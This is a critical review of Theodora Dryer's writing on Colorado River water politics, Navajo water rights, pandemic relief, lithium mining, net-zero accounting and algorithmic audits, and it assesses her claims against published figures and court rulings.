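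In 1962 Congress authorized an average diversion of 508,000 acre-feet a year for the project, so the disputed figure was about a third lower. Dryer's essay does not discuss the difference. It would help to know whether the students thought the diversion was too large, too small or badly justified.

They proposed small family farms and local Navajo cooperatives that would grow and distribute food, instead of large agribusiness. They also demanded open decision-making and a voice within the Native council. Dryer connects this with today's movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, whose supporters claim the right to collect, own and use all data about their peoples and territories.

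The students disputed the data, the goal and the choice of people who set the limits, so adding one more constraint would not have met their challenge. An algorithm cannot settle these disputes. It could find the cheapest way to feed the Navajo Nation from small farms, but only after somebody had chosen that goal. Dryer does not report that the students' statement changed the diversion, or estimate how much the cooperatives would have grown. The statement is good evidence that people at the time had thought of an alternative, but not of how well it would have worked.

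Dryer's criticism of official impact statements begins with who supplies the information, and she gives examples in her 2024 essay on climate technology. When the federal Bureau of Land Management prepared a statement on coal development in Colorado in 1976, a local representative complained that the bureau had asked the "impact makers" what they wanted and ignored the "impact getters". In 1981, farm workers in Clovis, New Mexico, challenged the Air Force's statement for the MX missile system because of the water the missiles would take. Dryer also draws on the sociologist Robert Bullard, who argued that environmental racism leaves its victims to prove the harm.

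Dryer also objects that many statements now use optimization algorithms and Monte Carlo methods, so that the check on a project shares the project's logic. This objection is much weaker than her complaint about one-sided data, because it groups together methods that do different jobs. A Monte Carlo analysis runs a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, such as wet and dry years, to show how far the results could spread. It doesn't maximize anything, and opponents of a dam could use it to show how often the reservoir would run low.

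### Who decides today

Optimization algorithms play a much smaller part in planning on the Colorado River than Dryer suggests in the Logic essay, where she claims that they still "control the distribution of resources" across the basin. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the large dams, plans with the Colorado River Simulation System. This model starts from assumed flows into the river and applies the operating rules to the reservoirs month by month. Guidelines adopted in 2007, for example, cut Arizona's supply by 320,000 acre-feet and Nevada's by 13,000 for any year in which officials expected Lake Mead to stand between 1,050 and 1,075 feet above sea level. Government negotiators settled those numbers, and the model calculates their consequences. It does not search for the most profitable use of the water. Researchers have, however, combined it with algorithms that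 search for better reservoir rules.

A simulation of legal rules can still leave out a water right that nobody has measured. An unmeasured right was close to the centre of Arizona v. Navajo Nation (2023), in which the Navajo wanted the federal government to assess their water needs and plan how to meet them. Runyon (2023), in *The Supreme Court rules against the Navajo Nation in Colorado River case*, traced the dispute to the 1868 peace treaty that created the reservation. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the treaty did not require the government to take active steps to secure water for the tribe.

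In the 2024 essay, Dryer says that the Court undermined the tribe's Winters rights "by claiming confusion about their water counts". This misdescribes the ruling. The majority accepted that the treaty had reserved water for the reservation, but ruled against the tribe because it found no duty in the treaty's text to secure that water, not because the figures were uncertain. The result still supports her wider concern, because the tribe's right remains unquantified and a planner cannot write it as a constraint such as *c* ≥ 150 until someone has established the figure.

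The river also has less water to divide. According to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026*, natural flows have been 21% below the twentieth-century average this century and 32% below it over the last seven years, at 10.3 million acre-feet a year. The 1922 compact allotted 15 million. Dryer borrows the term "crisis epistemology" from the philosopher Kyle Whyte for the habit of treating climate change as new and urgent, which hides its colonial causes and lets developers do as they please. Doug Kenney, who chairs the research group, partly agrees about the causes. He blames the "flawed math" of the legal shares as well as the worsening hydrology, though a fairer division would not restore the lost flow.

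The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026, and the states have failed to agree on new ones. *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (Cohen, 2026) reported that a final environmental impact statement covering ten years came out in July. On 21 August the Interior Department (2026) issued a ten-year framework, with detailed operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028. The department thanked the basin's 30 tribes for their feedback and said the guidelines used ideas from tribal proposals.

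ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) puts Arizona's loss at 760,000 acre-feet a year, or about 27% of its "total supply". That percentage matches the state's 2.8 million acre-foot share of the river, not its total supply, which includes other sources. According to Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet. The state sued within days of the decision.

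Arizona joined the case in October (Heath, 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). The district that runs the canal to Phoenix and Tucson has also asked to join. In November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). Unless a court steps in, the new guidelines will take effect in January 2027.

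## From history to arguments about AI and climate policy

Dryer began using her historical research to argue about policy in 2020, before she had published on the Colorado River. She was due to speak to physicists that March about AI, water data and farm technology, but the American Physical Society cancelled the meeting as COVID-19 spread. Her abstract for the talk called water data "a valuable information source extracted from these landscapes". Her later policy work is largely about who extracts this data.

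On 3 February 2021, Dryer spoke at a webinar hosted by the Greens/EFA, a group of green and regionalist parties in the European Parliament. The topic was whether AI would help or hinder the European Green Deal, the EU's plan to become climate neutral. The programme, *A Digital and Green Transition*, listed two other speakers, Fieke Jansen, a data justice researcher at Cardiff University, and Chris Adams, director of the Green Web Foundation. The organisers expected AI to help with renewable energy, transport and recycling, and asked how to limit the environmental damage AI itself causes.

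Dryer later cited her contribution as testimony, though the event was an online panel, not a formal hearing. In a 2023 guide for Branch, she and two co-authors wrote that the European Commission had "held a caucus" on AI and the Green New Deal in 2021. They probably meant this event, in which case they named the wrong host.

### Pandemic relief and water

The AI Now Institute published *Water Justice and Technology* on 10 January 2022. Its authors, Anson and colleagues, are 12 named people, including Dryer, and the Center for Interdisciplinary Environmental Justice, a collective to which Salomón belongs. Dryer edited it and wrote the long introduction.

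She argues there that governments described the pandemic's water problems as lost revenue, inefficiency and scarce supply. Problems described this way seem to need better management, so relief money goes to people who sell management tools, including AI. Meanwhile, the laws and pipes that left some people without safe water don't change.

Her survey covers mostly US measures. The largest were the CARES Act of March 2020, worth $2.2 trillion, and the American Rescue Plan of March 2021, worth $1.9 trillion. It also covers energy and climate bills, flood insurance extensions and help with unpaid water bills.

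Her best evidence is about delay. Flint, Michigan, where lead contaminated the water after a change of source in 2014, was due $94.7 million from the Rescue Plan. According to Dryer, the city had not spent it by the end of 2021 because local leaders were still working through outdated compliance rules. In the Navajo Nation, where about 30% of people lacked reliable clean drinking water, residents relied on local projects to make up for the failings of the CARES Act, although the Indian Health Service and its partners did receive $5.2 million from the act to improve access to water there.

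The evidence that relief money went to technology companies is much weaker. Dryer writes that the Rescue Plan is widely known as "the technology modernization fund", but that is a separate fund for government computer systems, which received $1 billion from the plan, or about 0.05% of the total. She calls the Clean Economy Jobs and Innovation Act "a major legislative order", but the bill passed only the House of Representatives and never became law. She found that the word "race" appeared in it fewer than 20 times and "efficiency" more than 280 times, which is roughly what one would expect of an energy bill.

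Her clearest example of spending on AI is a small Canadian award. In September 2020 a government-funded body gave the company Pani Energy $2.8 million for cloud-based AI to optimise desalination and other water processes. So the survey shows that officials often included technology in their plans, but it doesn't show that technology companies received much of the money.

The collection's introduction ends with six principles, including that relief is not the same as repair or reparations, that local people should lead water governance, and that climate policy should move "from decarbonizing to decolonizing". These would be hard to turn into law as they stand, but some contributors are more specific. Salomón wants Congress to repeal the Mining Law of 1872, which favours mining over other uses of much federal land, and to let tribes refuse projects on their historic homelands. Fushcia-Ann Hoover,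 who writes on urban flooding, cites an analysis of 119 planning documents from 19 US cities. Less than 1.2% of their criteria for placing green infrastructure, such as planted areas that soak up stormwater, mentioned environmental justice. Hoover wants planners to include environmental justice in these criteria.

In *Relief Remix*, Dryer and Salomón call official use of the word "relief" a form of "Orwellian double-speak". This description is hard to reconcile with the Navajo case, where relief money paid for access to water.

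### Floodgates and lithium

Two chapters of the collection illustrate its argument with cases from outside Washington. In the first, Dean Chahim describes how engineers in Mexico City came to decide which neighbourhoods would flood. The city lies in a closed basin and has been sinking for a century because it pumps out its groundwater. It depends on deep tunnels to carry away rain and sewage. The government opened the main tunnels in 1975, then connected more and more districts without enlarging the outlets. By 1999 the system was so overloaded that water burst from a shaft and flooded Ejército de Oriente, a working-class neighbourhood.

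Engineers then began to ration access to the tunnels. When they closed a floodgate, the water backed up into the local sewers and often into the streets. Under pressure from politicians, they routinely left the gates open in rich central districts and closed them in poor ones on the edge of the city. Some of those poor neighbourhoods flooded with up to a metre of sewage and rainwater, and the engineers spoke of "sacrificing" them. A new outlet tunnel has reduced these floods since 2019, but it discharges into the Mezquital Valley, where a flood in September 2021 killed 14 people.

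Chahim proposes new operating rules that would spread floodwater more fairly across the city. His case supports Dryer's view that running a water system is political, even when it looks like routine engineering. It gives less support to her criticism of algorithms, because in Mexico City people made the unfair decisions under pressure from others. A published rule that rotated the closures would be fairer, and software could apply it without intervention from politicians.

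Salomón's chapter is about lithium, the metal in electric car batteries. One of her cases is a mine planned at Thacker Pass in Nevada, which the Paiute and Shoshone call Peehee Mu'huh. US cavalry and settlers massacred Native people there in 1865. According to opponents' figures that Salomón cites, the mine would pump more than 5,000 acre-feet of water a year from an aquifer where existing water rights exceed the supply by 30,000 acre-feet.

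She also argues that the mine makes no sense for the climate, because it would emit about 2.3 tons of carbon for every ton of lithium it produced. This argument is weak. A typical electric car battery needs roughly 50 kilograms of lithium carbonate, so the mine would emit about 115 kilograms per car, which an average American petrol car emits in about nine days. Making the rest of the battery adds a good deal more, but the mine's own emissions hardly affect the comparison between electric and petrol cars. The burial ground and the aquifer, which a carbon count would leave out, are much better reasons to oppose the mine.

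### Refusing AI on the Colorado

In October 2023 Dryer published *No AI for the Colorado River* through the Water Studio. The essay begins by describing the law governing the river as "a form of colonial datafication", because it promises tribes a share of water that others have already overused. Dryer puts that share at 30%, while the 2022 collection puts it at more than a fifth, or over a trillion gallons. Either figure can be right, depending on the total used. A trillion gallons is about 3.1 million acre-feet, which is a fifth of the water allocated by the 1922 compact and 30% of the river's flow in recent years.

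Dryer had already set out the reasons for refusing AI. In her introduction to the collection by Anson and colleagues, she argues that AI systems use data from older canals, pipes and allocation rules, and that developers judge them by their efficiency. An automated system therefore can't "magically fix" infrastructure that people built to take water from others. In her 2021 essay for Logic, she had written of "an urgent need to abandon" optimization as a way of thinking about the river.

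Her position seems to have hardened. In 2022 she still asked policymakers to tie cloud-based AI to local conditions and to the history of who owned the water and the data, which would have allowed some uses of AI. The title of the 2023 essay rules out any use.

DataKind's *Data Science for Water Justice* (2023) came out about a month before Dryer's essay and takes a more hopeful approach to the same basin. DataKind, a nonprofit that provides data scientists to social organisations, looked for places where data science could bring "meaningful progress towards water justice". Under its framework, which covers projects at different scales, data scientists should start from justice goals. Dryer would presumably answer that good goals matter little if outsiders still own the data and choose the projects.

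But the Navajo Nation's experience supports DataKind's basic claim that data can help. During the pandemic, health engineers and their partners used digital mapping to find the areas that most needed safe water. Another aid was "the suitcase", a box containing a pump, a filtration system and an expansion tank. Dryer describes both and accepts that they helped, but says they did not solve the underlying inequality. In their Supreme Court case, the Navajo also asked for more data about their water.

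A tribe's right to refuse a technology is easier to defend than a ban on it. Salomón's proposed right to refuse could cover software as well as mines. A tribe could then reject a federal model of its water, demand changes to it, or commission its own. This would meet most of Dryer's objections without denying tribes a tool some may want.

AInauten's *AI Models Map the Colorado River's Hard Choices*, an automated summary of a 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a growing set of machine-learning tools in the basin. Federal managers are also running millions of simulations. According to the summary, the models inform decisions but do not make them.

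### Carbon counts and net zero

A country or company meets a net-zero target by removing as much greenhouse gas as it still emits, or by paying others to cut or remove that amount. In *Computing Net Zero* (2023), Lin, Dryer and Rodgers object that the calculations behind such targets can "conceal who wins, loses, and profits".

For example, a company that emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 tonnes of offsets can report net zero, and so can a company that emits 5 tonnes and removes 5. If neither the offsets nor the removals work, the first company has added 100 tonnes to the atmosphere and the second only 5.

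Lin and her co-authors also criticize net zero for treating the history of industrial capitalism as "an equally shared history". They cite an estimate that 23 rich countries have produced half of all historical carbon dioxide emissions. Another concern is who owns the tools for working with climate and forest data. Google offers its Earth Engine free to scientists in poorer countries. In Indonesia, according to Lin's research, public institutes now have to provide the same services with far fewer resources.

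But nobody can limit emissions without measuring them. A regulator can't enforce a cap of 50 tonnes if it can't tell whether a factory emits 40 or 400. The estimate about the 23 countries is itself a carbon count, made by adding up each country's emissions over time. Carbon counts hide responsibility when they subtract offsets from emissions and leave out past emissions. Governments could fix much of this by publishing separate figures for emissions, offsets and historical totals, though these would still not show who lost land or water.

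Dryer's own collective accepts most of this reply, despite its doubts about carbon counting. In the carbon-accounting guide released with the launch statement by Dryer and colleagues, Pasek and Wiessner call carbon accounts "necessary snapshots". In the policy guide for Branch, Dryer and her co-writers call for stronger internal measures at technology companies as well as firmer regulation. They also point out that many US technology companies began counting their emissions because they expected a 2009 climate bill to pass, though it never did.

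The same guide has a better example of people being misled by numbers. Climate modellers could show how to meet the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 and 2°C only by assuming that the world would remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The method in their models was to grow plants, burn them and capture the carbon, which would have required an area the size of India. Most policymakers heard only that the targets were possible.

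Dryer is less careful in her 2024 essay for the Social Science Research Council. She writes that under the Kyoto Protocol and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, all peoples have historically been "held equally culpable". In fact the protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries, because they had emitted the most.

She also cites an estimate that US and Israeli forces released more than 250,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in six months of the war in Gaza and, as a critic of carbon counts, asks how such data could bring justice. The question is fair, but her claim that these emissions make up nearly 4% "on the global register" is wrong. The world emits about 37 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so the right figure is about 0.0007%.

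### Audits and the "critique industry"

The 2024 essay centres on "artifice", Dryer's word for the spectacles, technologies and ways of knowing that make violence and injustice seem normal. She says its opposite is clarity, which is not necessarily the same as truth. Her main examples are carbon accounting, cloud seeding and environmental impact statements, but she also includes much of the criticism of AI. She argues that critics now offer algorithmic audits as solutions to "vaguely defined environmental and climate problems". She says this "critique industry" feeds the development of the technology it criticises.

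She doesn't explain in detail how this happens. One possibility is that an auditor checks only whether a system does its job properly, for example whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. The developer could then correct the mistakes and advertise the system as audited, without anyone having asked whether it should exist. An auditor could confirm every figure in a water-allocation program that left out a tribe's rights. Dryer names no audit that had this effect, so her charge is plausible but unproven.

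Supporters of audits have a good answer, which is that companies would be the only judges of their own systems if critics stayed away. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI companies' own tests are insufficient and that outside researchers need legal protection and proper channels for reporting flaws.

Audits can also help end a project. MIT Technology Review reported in June 2025 on Smart Check, a system that Amsterdam built to flag suspicious welfare applications. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. After the city adjusted the model, a live pilot showed new biases against Dutch citizens and women, and Amsterdam dropped the system. Dryer could reply that a council representing welfare recipients had opposed it from the beginning, so the city could have reached the same decision sooner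 by listening to the council.

Dryer values work that closely resembles an audit. She praises *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, a 1987 study by a church body, the Commission for Racial Justice. The commission used statistics to show that hazardous waste sites were disproportionately close to people of colour. It chose its own question and did not work for the waste companies. Her objection therefore applies best to audits in which the developer sets the terms and no result could stop the project.

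### Control of water and water use

Most public debate about AI and water is about how much water data centres use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. The direct use equals roughly 0.5% of the Colorado River's recent annual flow, although a single large site can strain a local supply.

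Dryer also objects to AI's use of water and other resources, but her main question is who controls water when algorithms help to allocate it. Cooling data centers more efficiently would not answer that question. In the 2022 collection, she warns that technology companies could "monopolize water information" and so control decisions about who gets water. For example, a town that rents its water model from a company might be unable to check why the model recommends cutting off one district before another.

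Goldsmith and Dornan introduced their 2022 interview with Dryer by imagining a future in which AI systems control access to water and only people who can pay are secure. Their scenario goes well beyond anything now happening on the Colorado River, where officials still set the water cuts.

Neither the 2024 essay nor Dryer's introduction to the 2022 collection discusses alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or the risk that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Her closest remark, in the essay, is that AI is "not superhuman nor supernatural". The remark is about AI's dependence on human labour, water and other resources, and does not show what she thinks about catastrophic risk.
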